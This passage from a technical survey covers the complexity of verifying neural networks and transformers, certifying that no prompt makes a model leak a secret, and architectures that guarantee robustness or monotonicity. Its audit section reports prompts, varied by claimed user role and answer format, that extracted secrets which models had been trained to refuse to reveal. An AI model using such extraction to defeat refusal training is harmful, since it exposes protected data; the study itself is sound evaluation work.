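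Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but Alsmann and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard (2021) showing that the mismatch can invalidate formal guarantees. They argue that tools should verify the rounded network directly, and that this is feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" because the problem remains in NP. This is too optimistic about running time, because two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time in practice, and rounding destroys the structure that made the exact problem manageable. Within one activation pattern, the rounded network is a step function with many tiny steps, so a single linear program no longer describes it.

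The alternative is to keep the exact calculation and add a bound on the rounding error. If rounding can change N's output by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact output never falls below −0.499 also shows that the output on the chip never falls below −0.5. The bound must cover every order in which the chip might add the numbers, and it usually grows with the size and depth of the network. If it exceeds the margin by which the exact output satisfies the specification, the verifier must return "unknown", even when the property holds.

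## Transformers: how attention, precision and prompt length decide what can be checked

The ReLU networks discussed so far take a fixed number of inputs, whereas a transformer takes text of varying length. A long enough prompt can contain the record of an entire computation, and for some classes of transformer this makes verification undecidable. Fixed precision or a limit on prompt length makes verification decidable, but polynomial-time algorithms exist only for transformers with very limited attention.

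Most of the theory concerns whether any input makes the transformer accept, meaning that it gives one particular output. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, explain why this question can stand for verification in general. For example, to verify that a transformer accepts a file only if a value follows every key, we have to show that it accepts no file that breaks this rule. The simplest specification of this kind is that the transformer accepts nothing. If that is hard to check, then verification is hard for every specification language that includes it. For a language model, "accept" can mean that the most probable next token is a forbidden one.

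Most of these results concern a single pass through the network. A transformer that reads its own output back in can carry out any computation, given enough steps and precision.

### Prompts that record a computation

A transformer cannot run an arbitrary program to its end in a single pass, but if the prompt contains a record of the program's run, the transformer only has to check that each step follows from the one before. If it accepts exactly the complete, correct records, it accepts some prompt if and only if the program halts.

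Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange use this idea to prove that the question is undecidable for a class of encoders, which are transformers that read the whole input and return one result. Their records are tilings. A tile is a square with a label on each side, and labels must match where tiles touch. We can choose tiles so that each row describes a program's memory at one moment and fits only on top of a row describing the moment before. The rows have one tile, then two, then three and so on, because a program can start using at most one new memory cell at each step.

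The prompt lists the tiles row by row, so the rows end at positions 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The tile at position 5 lies directly above the one at position 3, and the transformer has to find such pairs to compare their labels. Encoders in this class can do so because they receive with each token its position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i, which is the position where row i ends.

The proof still works if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. In a prompt of a million tokens, the position takes 20 bits and the sum takes 39.

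### Polynomial equations in two layers

Real transformers do not receive such sums. They also use softmax, whereas the encoders in this proof use hardmax, which divides attention equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that the question is undecidable even without such sums or hardmax. Their transformers have two softmax layers and no information about token order, so they can only count tokens.

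Suppose a prompt contains x copies of the letter a and y copies of b, followed by an end marker, and the transformer should accept if x² − 2y² = 1. Let n = x + y.

1. In the first layer, all attention scores are 0, so softmax gives each of the n + 1 positions the same weight. Every position receives the share of a's, x/(n + 1).
2. Each position that holds an a keeps this number, and every other position replaces it with 0. One ReLU neuron can do this by computing ReLU(u − (1 − v)), where u is the share and v is 1 for an a and 0 otherwise.
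3. The second layer averages again. Since x of the n + 1 positions hold x/(n + 1), the average is x²/(n + 1)².

The same steps give y²/(n + 1)² for the b's and 1/(n + 1)² for the end marker. The last part of the network combines them into (x² − 2y² − 1)/(n + 1)² and accepts the prompt if the result is zero. For the prompt *aaabb*, the result is 9/36 − 8/36 − 1/36 = 0.

Adding variables can turn any polynomial equation into quadratic ones like this. For example, x³ = y becomes z = x² and xz = y. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, which settled Hilbert's tenth problem. So no verifier can decide, for every transformer of this kind, whether it accepts at least one prompt.

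The network has to distinguish numbers that are very close together. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps 24 significant bits, so once x reaches 4,096, it can no longer reliably represent x² and x² + 1 as different numbers. The proof again works with logarithmic precision but not with fixed precision.

Transformers can learn to do such counting approximately. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, small softmax encoders learned to decide whether the number of b's is at most the kth power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. They were at least 99% accurate on new strings of up to 500 letters and at least 94% accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000. These inequalities are much easier than the equations in the proof, so the experiment does not show that trained models are undecidable in practice.

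### Fixed precision

With a fixed number of bits per value, a transformer can distinguish only finitely many positions, and its position codes must eventually repeat. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that this has much the same effect as limiting input length. For encoders with periodic position codes, the question is in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary position codes, it is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

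Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, give an exact classification for a simpler model called the unique hard attention transformer. In each attention step, every position scores the positions it can draw on and copies the vector from the one with the highest score. A fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the leftmost or the rightmost position. A mask may limit each position to earlier ones, as in language models, or to later ones. The transformer has no other information about order.

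A verifier can decide whether such a transformer accepts any input by translating it, layer by layer, into linear temporal logic. This logic describes sequences with phrases such as "at some earlier position" and "ever since". For example, a formula can express that every b comes immediately after an a. The numbers in the network never need more than polynomially many bits, so at most exponentially many vectors can occur. For each possible vector, the verifier writes a formula that is true at exactly the positions that hold it. With rightmost tie-breaking, the formula for an attention step requires that an earlier position holds a certain vector, that no position between it and the current one has an equal or higher score, and that no position further back has a higher score.

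The complete formula is at most exponentially longer than the transformer's description. Deciding whether any sequence satisfies a formula takes memory polynomial in the formula's length, so the whole procedure takes exponential memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that exponential memory is essentially unavoidable, because the question is EXPSPACE-complete. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs is also EXPSPACE-complete.

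### Why a compact model can be hard to check

The hardness proof relies on counters. Consider a prompt made of blocks, each with an N-bit number, a tile and a separator:

0000 *tile* # 0001 *tile* # 0010 *tile* # … 1111 *tile* #

At each separator, the transformer copies the information from the previous separator and checks that the number has increased by one. The network's size only needs to be polynomial in N, although a full row has 2^N blocks, which is more than a million when N = 20.

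After the last number, the counter returns to zero and a new row begins. Each tile must fit the tile below it, which is in the block with the same number in the previous row. The attention score is the number of the N bits that agree, so all earlier blocks with the same number tie for the highest score, and rightmost tie-breaking picks the most recent. A small transformer can therefore check the record of a program that uses 2^N memory cells, for any number of steps.

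One such program counts through every value of a 2^n-bit number, which takes at least 2^(2^n) steps. With n = 10, the shortest prompt that the corresponding transformer accepts has at least 2^1,024 tokens, or about 10^308, so no test will ever find it.

Bergsträßer and colleagues express this in terms of succinctness, meaning how briefly different formalisms can describe the same behaviour. They compare transformers with finite automata, which read one symbol at a time and move between a finite number of states. Checking whether an automaton accepts anything is easy, because a verifier only has to follow the transitions from the starting state. For the same reason, an automaton that accepts at least one string accepts one no longer than its number of states. An automaton equivalent to the transformer above would therefore need at least 2^1,024 states. More generally, some transformers are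 doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent automaton, and exponentially smaller than any equivalent formula of temporal logic. Conversely, every such formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger.

These results have two limits. First, they assume unique hard attention, while real models use softmax. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes unique hard attention as a common simplifying assumption. For every fixed-precision softmax transformer, there is a unique hard attention transformer that recognises the same set of strings, but the two may differ greatly in size. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether softmax transformers are equally succinct. Second, the proof requires networks that contain huge counters, and there is little evidence on whether training produces them. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot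 encode such counters, which might be easier to verify.

### Leftmost or rightmost

The tie-breaking rule alone can affect how hard the question is. When every layer uses a mask that lets each position attend only to earlier ones, the question is EXPSPACE-hard with rightmost tie-breaking, but Bergsträßer and colleagues show that it is in NEXPTIME with leftmost tie-breaking.

With leftmost tie-breaking, the transformer finds the first block with a given number instead of the most recent one. It would then compare every tile in a column with the tile in the bottom row, so it could not check that each row follows from the one before. The translated formulas need only the phrase "at some earlier position", and satisfiability for these simpler formulas is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. Since the formula may be exponentially long, the question is in NEXPTIME.

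NEXPTIME is still far too hard for practical use, and the restriction also reduces what the model can do. Leftmost transformers can recognise only what these simpler formulas can describe, and the formulas cannot express "immediately before". So no transformer in this class can correctly decide, for strings of every length, whether each b comes immediately after an a.

Tie-breaking also explains why fixed precision leads to NEXPTIME in one paper and EXPSPACE in the other. The encoders that Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange study have no mask, and those that use hardmax average over tied positions. Because their position codes also repeat, these encoders have no equivalent way to pick out the most recent of many matching blocks.

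### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a hidden state, a list of D numbers that summarises everything it has read. If each number has k bits, there are at most 2^(kD) possible states, so the network is a finite automaton. A verifier can check whether the network accepts any input by exploring the states the network can reach. However, even a small network with 1,000 16-bit numbers can have 2^16,000 states.

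Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study a recent kind of recurrent network that some developers use in place of transformers. A state-space model multiplies its old state by a gate and adds an increment:

new state = gate(token) · old state + increment(token).

In exact arithmetic, the question is undecidable for these models too. The proof uses programs that have only two counters and can add 1, subtract 1 or test for zero. Such programs can compute anything a computer can. The input lists the steps of a run, and the model tracks both counters in its state and accepts if every step is valid. Bollig covers a similar undecidability result for recurrent networks in general. Logarithmic precision does not make the question decidable either.

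With a fixed number of bits, the question is PSPACE-complete for state-space models whose gates are diagonal, meaning each number in the state has its own multiplier. The verifier needs only polynomial memory because, as in the argument about finite machines, it can keep one state at a time and count its steps without storing the whole automaton.

PSPACE is a proper subset of EXPSPACE, so these recurrent networks are easier to verify than masked hard-attention transformers of the same size. A recurrent network can also use one bit to track whether it has read an odd or even number of a's, which masked hard-attention transformers cannot do for strings of every length. However, some tasks that a small transformer can perform require an exponentially larger recurrent network. On such a task, a developer who switched to a recurrent network for easier verification could lose the whole advantage.

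### Prompts of limited length

Every deployed model has fixed precision and a maximum prompt length, so none of the undecidability results applies to it directly. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that with a limit of n tokens, the question is decidable for every kind of transformer whose output a computer can calculate. For transformers at least as expressive as their tiling encoders, the difficulty depends on how n is written in the input to the problem. If n is written in unary, with one symbol per token, the question is NP-complete. If n is written as an ordinary number, the question is NEXPTIME-complete, because one more digit allows prompts ten times as long.

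For a particular product, the first version is more informative. Suppose a model accepts up to a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are about 10^5,000,000 possible prompts, but anyone who finds a bad one can show that it is bad by running the model once.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study how hard it is to prove that no prompt makes a model reveal a secret. They fix a set of permitted prompts, a rule for choosing output tokens, and a program that decides whether an output counts as a leak. In general, finding a leaking prompt is NP-complete and proving that none exists is co-NP-complete. The hardness proof uses a model that prints the secret exactly when the prompt encodes a truth assignment that satisfies a given formula.

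If the model picks tokens at random, the developer may instead want to prove that the probability of a leak never exceeds a threshold such as 1%. This is harder in general, because even a verifier that knew the worst prompt would still have to work out what share of the random choices leads to a leak. The extra difficulty disappears if the only random choice is one final draw from a table of probabilities that the model computes efficiently. The verifier can then add up the probabilities of the leaking outputs, and certification is in co-NP again.

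### One global head

Feng and Stiller also identify a class of transformers for which certification takes polynomial time. In the simplest case, the model has one attention layer with one head, meaning one set of attention weights, and chooses between two output tokens, "leak" and "safe". The token at position i has a positive weight bᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head computes the weighted average of the values, and the model leaks if this average exceeds a threshold t:

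(b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … ) > t.

Multiplying both sides by the sum of the weights, which is positive, gives

b₁(v₁ − t) + b₂(v₂ − t) + … > 0.

Each position now contributes its own term, which doesn't depend on the other tokens. The verifier can therefore choose the token with the largest term at each position and check whether the total is positive. Here is an example with three positions, two possible tokens and t = 0.5:

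| Position | Term for token 0 | Term for token 1 | Larger term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5 | 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.1 | 3 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.2 | 1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.3 | −0.2 |

The largest possible total is −0.1, so none of the eight prompts leaks. For 100 positions, the verifier would calculate 200 terms instead of trying 2^100 prompts.

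The method also works if local layers come before the global head. In a local layer with window w, each position draws only on itself and the w − 1 positions before it. After several local layers, the term at each position depends on the last R tokens. With two layers and a window of 4, for example, R is 7. The verifier can no longer choose each token separately, because neighbouring terms share tokens, so it uses dynamic programming:

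1. Go through the prompt from left to right. For every possible combination of the last R − 1 tokens, store the largest total that any beginning of a prompt ending in that combination can reach.
2. To add a token, calculate the new term from the last R tokens and add it to the stored total.
3. If several beginnings now end in the same R − 1 tokens, keep only the one with the largest total. Their later terms will be identical, so the others can never overtake it.
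4. At the end of the prompt, check whether any stored total is positive.

The last few tokens also affect the scores at every other position, so the verifier repeats the procedure for each possible ending. The running time grows roughly as the vocabulary size raised to a power proportional to R. This is polynomial in the prompt's length if the vocabulary is fixed and R grows no faster than the logarithm of that length.

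With two possible tokens and R = 7, the verifier stores 64 totals at each position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and R = 3, it would store 10 billion. The theorem also assumes that the model calculates the final average exactly and has no feedforward network or normalisation after that step, whereas ordinary language models have both.

The restriction also prevents every model in this class from determining whether two tokens match if they are more than R positions apart and neither is near the end of the prompt. Suppose both tokens can be 0 or 1 and the rest of the prompt stays the same. Since no term depends on both tokens, the totals for 01 and 10 add up to the same number as the totals for 00 and 11. So the totals cannot be positive for both mismatches and negative for both matches. A language model needs simple comparisons like this to detect, for instance, that a name on the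 first page also appears on the third.

### Two heads or two global layers

With two heads in the global layer, the model adds two weighted averages that have different denominators. Multiplying out the denominators produces products of terms from different positions, so the verifier can no longer treat the positions separately. Feng and Stiller prove that certification is then co-NP-complete. They start from the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly half the total. Each position stands for one number, and the token at that position determines whether the number is included. The denominators of the two heads always add up to the same constant, so the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they are equal. This happens when the included numbers make up half the total, and the model leaks only in that case.

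This hardness depends on having to distinguish scores that may be above or below zero by an exponentially small amount. If the largest score over all prompts is clearly positive or clearly negative, an approximate method can determine which in polynomial time for any fixed number of heads. If the number of heads can grow, the problem is hard even when the largest score is clearly above or below zero.

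Two global layers with one head each also make certification co-NP-complete, even with a clear margin. The proof uses Max-Cut, the problem of deciding whether a graph's vertices can be split into two groups with at least K edges between them. The prompt assigns each vertex to a group. The first layer checks whether each edge connects the two groups, using a separate position for each edge, and the second layer adds up the results. Local layers cannot do this because each one attends to only a short stretch of the prompt.

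Feng and Stiller also show that certification with one global head is co-NP-complete if the local windows are long, for example if R is the square root of the prompt's length. For windows only slightly longer than logarithmic, they prove that no polynomial-time verifier exists if the exponential-time hypothesis is true. This result therefore needs the same caution as the lower bound for ReLU networks that assumes the same hypothesis.

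The table below lists how hard it is to decide whether a model accepts (or leaks on) at least one prompt. Where the entry is "NP-complete", proving that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete.

| Model class | Prompt length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with hardmax and position sums, exact or logarithmic precision | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Two softmax layers without position information, exact or logarithmic precision | Unlimited | Undecidable |
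| Encoder with fixed precision and periodic position codes | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Encoder with fixed precision and arbitrary position codes | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique hard attention in general | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique hard attention, earlier positions only, leftmost tie-breaking | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| State-space model, exact or logarithmic precision | Unlimited | Undecidable |
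| State-space model with diagonal gates, fixed precision | Unlimited | PSPACE-complete |
| Encoder with hardmax and position sums | At most n tokens, each counted | NP-complete |
| Encoder with hardmax and position sums | At most n tokens, n written as a number | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Short local windows, then one global head | Limited | Polynomial time |
| One global layer with two heads | Limited | NP-complete |
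| Two global layers with one head each | Limited | NP-complete |

### What audits miss

The polynomial-time method works because it uses the model's weights. An auditor who can only send prompts and read the replies has to try every permitted prompt before ruling out a leak, since any untried prompt might cause one. Feng and Stiller measured how much such audits miss when they stop early.

Researchers trained two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise made-up 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. This gave 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model. For each secret, they wrote and ran 4,096 prompts, which combined eight options for each of four features, such as the role the user claims to have and the format of the answer. In 30 of the 48 combinations, at least one prompt extracted the secret.

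For those 30 combinations, an auditor who tried 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would have, on average, a 41% chance of missing every leak. Most of the misses come from 13 combinations in which at most seven prompts leak. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor has to try 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it. Finding no leak in 256 random prompts is weak evidence that no prompt leaks, because at 95% confidence as many as 46 prompts could still leak.

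Choosing prompts that resemble earlier successes did not solve this problem, since the strategy has no successes to work from until it finds the first leak. With 256 prompts, it found about 28% of the leaking prompts for each secret, compared with 6% for random choice, but it still missed every leak in about 43% of cases.

The 4,096 prompts are also a tiny fraction of what users can type. In a separate experiment, a search program that could rewrite its prompts extracted one secret that none of these prompts had revealed when the models processed them one at a time.

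Even a complete check gave different results depending on how the models ran. Of the 48 combinations, 30 leaked when the models processed prompts one at a time and 31 leaked when they processed them in batches of eight. The extra combination leaked on only one prompt, which did not leak when the model processed it alone. Across all combinations, 2,658 pairs of a prompt and a combination leaked in at least one of the two runs, and the runs disagreed on 342 of them. Repeating the one-at-a-time run in the same order reproduced every output, so the differences did not come from random sampling. Batching can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them, but the two runs also used different code, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. A certificate for a deployed model would have to specify the batch size and software as well as the weights, or prove that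 the result holds for every configuration in use.

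## Architectures that guarantee a property by construction

If every model in a class has the property, a verifier only has to confirm that a given model belongs to the class, for instance by checking the signs of its weights. Developers can build such classes for a few kinds of property, including limits on the output, robustness and monotonicity. Each restriction makes one kind of property easy to guarantee, but most other properties of the network remain as hard to verify as before.

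### Output layers that allow only permitted values

The infusion pump described earlier should deliver between 0 and 5 millilitres an hour. A final layer can guarantee this for any weights by replacing the network's raw output g with the nearest permitted value, min(max(g, 0), 5).

The same idea works for several outputs at once. Suppose a network sets the power of n generators, which together must meet a demand D. If the raw outputs are g₁, …, gₙ, the final layer adds (D − g₁ − … − gₙ)/n to each, which gives the nearest outputs with the right total. If the outputs must satisfy many linear inequalities, the layer must solve a small optimisation problem on every run to find the nearest permitted point. The layer is present during training, so the network's weights can adapt to it, unlike with a filter added to a finished model.

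Such a layer need not make the class less expressive. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, and a point already in the set stays where it is. So if the permitted set is convex and contains the correct output, the layer's output is at least as close to the correct output as the raw output was. If the permitted set has gaps, the layer's output can jump. For example, if the pump must either be off or deliver at least 2 millilitres an hour, the nearest permitted value jumps from 0 to 2 as g passes 1, so a tiny change in a sensor reading can switch the pump on.

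The layer enforces only constraints that we can write down for a single output. A pump whose output is clipped can still deliver 5 millilitres to a patient who needs none. Clipping also does not make a network robust, because robustness depends on how the outputs for two different inputs compare.

### Lipschitz networks

A function F is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

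‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. A classifier computes one score per class and answers with the highest. If the highest score leads the runner-up by a margin m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·L) can change the answer, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain.

A perturbation of length r moves the list of scores by at most L·r. The answer can change only if another score gains at least m on the highest. The smallest change that does this lowers the highest score by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, which has length √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. The answer therefore stays the same as long as L·r is less than m/√2. If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 3.4 and 2.0, the margin m is 1.4 and the certified radius is about 0.99. A single run of the network gives both the answer and its radius.

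Finding a good value of L is difficult. A layer's constant is the most its weight matrix can stretch any vector, since ReLU never increases distances. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the network, but it is often far too large. For example, the first layer of the network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) turns x into the pair (x, x − 1), which stretches distances by √2, and the subtraction can stretch them by another √2. The product is 2, although N never changes by more than x does. If every layer of a 32-layer network made the bound twice as large as necessary, the bound would be about 4 billion times too high and the certified radii would be too small to be useful.

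Developers therefore give every layer a constant of 1. The tightest way is to use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Brau and colleagues describe three methods:

- Penalise weights during training for departing from orthogonality. This brings them close but guarantees nothing.
- Compute the weights from free parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
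- Change the training algorithm so that each step leads from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Training must also produce large margins, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has certificates that are correct but cover distances too small to be useful. A large margin is not enough without a bound on L, since it can vanish after a small change to the input. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes. In an ordinary network the margin starts at 10.2 but vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network guarantees its answer for the same picture up to a distance of about 0.24.

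The guarantee depends on L being right. A common way to calculate how far a matrix stretches vectors approaches the answer from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that a team building a formally verified certifier found exploitable errors in an earlier program. In one demonstration, the faulty program certified a model on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although adversarial examples existed within the certified radius. Methods that approach the answer from above don't make L too small when stopped early, but they must still allow for rounding.

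### How accurate Lipschitz networks are

A certificate proves only that a network gives the same answer for every image within the radius, and that answer can be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

The best published results come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Their network combines orthogonal matrices with a step that shifts some of the image's features by one pixel, so that neighbouring positions can interact. Image networks normally use convolutions for this, which compute weighted sums of nearby pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly flip its sign. (The proof assumes that the image wraps around at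 its edges.)

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, from 2025, and the older LiResNet. ImageNet is a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10, plus generated training images | BRONet's layers | 87.2% | 78.3% | 36/255 |
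| CIFAR-10, plus generated training images | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 |
| ImageNet, plus generated training images | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% | 36/255 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 18.8% | 14.2% | 1 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

These radii are small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 steps out of 255, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step. At three times that radius, the best LipNeXt model's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 81.7% to 55.8%.

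Unrestricted classifiers exceed 99% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, but the best ones are first trained on very large collections of other images. ResNet-50, a standard network with about 26 million parameters, is a fairer comparison for ImageNet. It reaches 76% to 80% when trained on ImageNet alone, while LipNeXt reaches 57% with 2 billion parameters. On hard images, the restriction lowers ordinary accuracy by around 20 percentage points, even with far more parameters.

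Wider models and more training data increase certified accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the network four times as wide, which takes about 16 times as many parameters. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy, so steady gains require exponentially more data.

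In principle, the model class contains much better networks. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that if inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, some Lipschitz function classifies all of them correctly with a certificate of radius ε. The function's score can be the distance to the boundary between the classes, since that distance changes no faster than the input does. Universal approximation theorems also establish that a model class contains a network arbitrarily close to any function of a certain kind. Brau and colleagues cite such theorems for several 1-Lipschitz designs with a single output, and note that the question is open for several outputs.

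None of these theorems bounds the size of the network or shows that training on a realistic number of images will find it. The loss in accuracy may therefore come from the available designs, training methods and data rather than from the Lipschitz condition itself. The rise in LipNeXt's scores is some evidence for this.

A Lipschitz bound also does little to make exact questions about the output easier to answer. Any ReLU network can be made 1-Lipschitz by scaling down each layer and adjusting the biases to match, without changing which inputs give a positive output. Deciding whether a 1-Lipschitz ReLU network ever has a positive output is therefore NP-hard, as it is for ReLU networks in general. The bound does allow approximate answers when there are very few input variables. For a 1-Lipschitz network with one input between 0 and 2, running it at 201 evenly spaced points gives its maximum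 output to within 0.005. With ten such inputs, a grid with the same spacing has about 10²³ points.

### Lipschitz transformers

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The attention weights depend on products of input vectors, so the larger the vectors, the more a small change in one can shift attention between very different vectors. Developers can replace the products with a more stable measure of similarity, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

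*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how much capability a transformer can lose under a tight Lipschitz bound. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. The restricted model matched the ordinary one only when its bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. The model's actual sensitivity may be far lower, since the bound multiplies the worst cases of all its layers, but a certificate has to use the bound.

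Text also needs a different measure of distance. Brau and colleagues measure it by the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, and bound each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to that distance. One run is then enough to certify that no change of up to, say, two edits can alter a classifier's answer. But a single edit, such as adding "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, and then the answer should change.

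### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if raising any input never lowers the output. Developers can guarantee this by making every weight non-negative and using an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU. Raising an input then never lowers any neuron's output, so it never lowers the network's output either. If the output should fall as some input rises, the developer reverses that input's sign first.

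If a network's output never decreases when any input increases, its output range is easy to check. When each input xᵢ lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) for every permitted x, so the verifier can find the exact minimum and maximum by running the network twice, at a and at b. With 20 inputs, the box of permitted values has about a million corners, but the verifier only needs to check these two.

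Combining non-negative weights with ReLU makes the network convex as well as monotone, which restricts it more than intended. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, whereas many useful monotone functions flatten out, as the square root does. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, show that no such network can approximate √x on [0, 1] with a maximum error below 1/8. Suppose the error is at most c. The network's output is then at most c at x = 0 and at most 1 + c at x = 1, so by convexity it is at most 1/4 + c at x = 1/4. But √(1/4) = 1/2, so the output there must also be at least 1/2 − c, which requires c to be at least 1/8.

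One repair is to alternate ReLU with its mirror image, min(0, t), which also never falls but bends the other way. The example network N, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, is monotone but not convex. With both activations and only positive weights, we can write it as

N(x) = ReLU(1 + min(0, x − 1)).

Steeper ramps of this kind approximate steps, and sums of steps approximate any rising function of one input. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) proves that four layers with alternating activations can approximate any such function of any number of inputs. It also shows that ReLU alone suffices if all the weights are non-positive and the number of layers is even. In the design it recommends, the sign of a weight determines which version of the activation the layer applies, so the weights need no constraint during training.

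The checking shortcut requires every input to have its own separate range. If the specification can link inputs, verifying monotone networks is NP-hard again. Suppose the inputs come in pairs with y = 1 − x, such as two shares of a total. A positive weight on y can then replace any negative weight on x, which makes the one-hidden-layer network from the 3-SAT proof monotone. Its distance terms become ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(y − ½), and its clause terms become expressions such as min(0, a + b′ + c − 1), where b′ = 1 − b.

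### The cost of monotonicity

Monotone networks can approximate every monotone function but may need to be very large. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers suffice for networks whose neurons output 0 or 1. Their size formula gives about 10¹⁶ neurons for approximating a 1-Lipschitz function of ten inputs with an error of 0.1. A better construction might need fewer, but they also prove that for some monotone functions every monotone network of this type is exponentially larger than an ordinary one. Ordinary networks can sometimes be much smaller because their intermediate results can fall as the inputs rise, even if the final output never does. *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (2024) gives similar exponential lower bounds on the size of other monotone networks and of input-convex ones.

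These are worst cases, and on real tabular data monotonicity constraints often reduce predictive performance only slightly. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained models to predict loan defaults or bankruptcies on five public datasets, with and without the constraints. The models were collections of decision trees, not neural networks. The constraints lowered AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters, by an average of 0.1% on the largest dataset, which had 829,347 training loans, and by 2.4% on a dataset with 7,352 Polish companies for training.

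For the Polish companies, the constraints also raised the Brier score, which measures the error of the predicted probabilities, by about 13%. Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 financial figures in that dataset, compared with three of eight in the largest dataset. A lender that uses the model only to rank applicants might accept the loss, but one that sets interest rates from the probabilities might not.

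There is less evidence on neural networks. Sartor and colleagues' network matched or beat every method it was compared with on five datasets. On one of them, which covers heart disease, it reached 94% accuracy and the next best method reached 90%. All the methods were monotone, so this comparison does not measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

Each of Koklev's datasets had some inputs with no constraint, usually because the right direction was unclear. The two-run method does not work for models with unconstrained inputs, because a verifier can fix the constrained inputs at their lowest or highest values but still has to search over all the others.

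### Input-convex networks

Some applications need convexity. An input-convex network uses ReLU and has non-negative weights in every layer after the first. The first layer's weights can have any sign, so the output can fall as well as rise, but its graph is always bowl-shaped. A controller could use such a network to predict the energy use of each possible setting and search for the one that uses least. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that this search is NP-hard for an ordinary network but takes polynomial time for a convex one.

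The verifier does not need to determine which neurons are on. For a neuron with weighted sum t, it introduces a variable z and requires only z ≥ t and z ≥ 0. These constraints allow z to exceed max(0, t), but because all later weights are non-negative, a larger z can never lower the network's output. The smallest possible output is therefore the same as if z were exactly max(0, t), and a single linear program finds it, where the general method may need 2^k linear programs.

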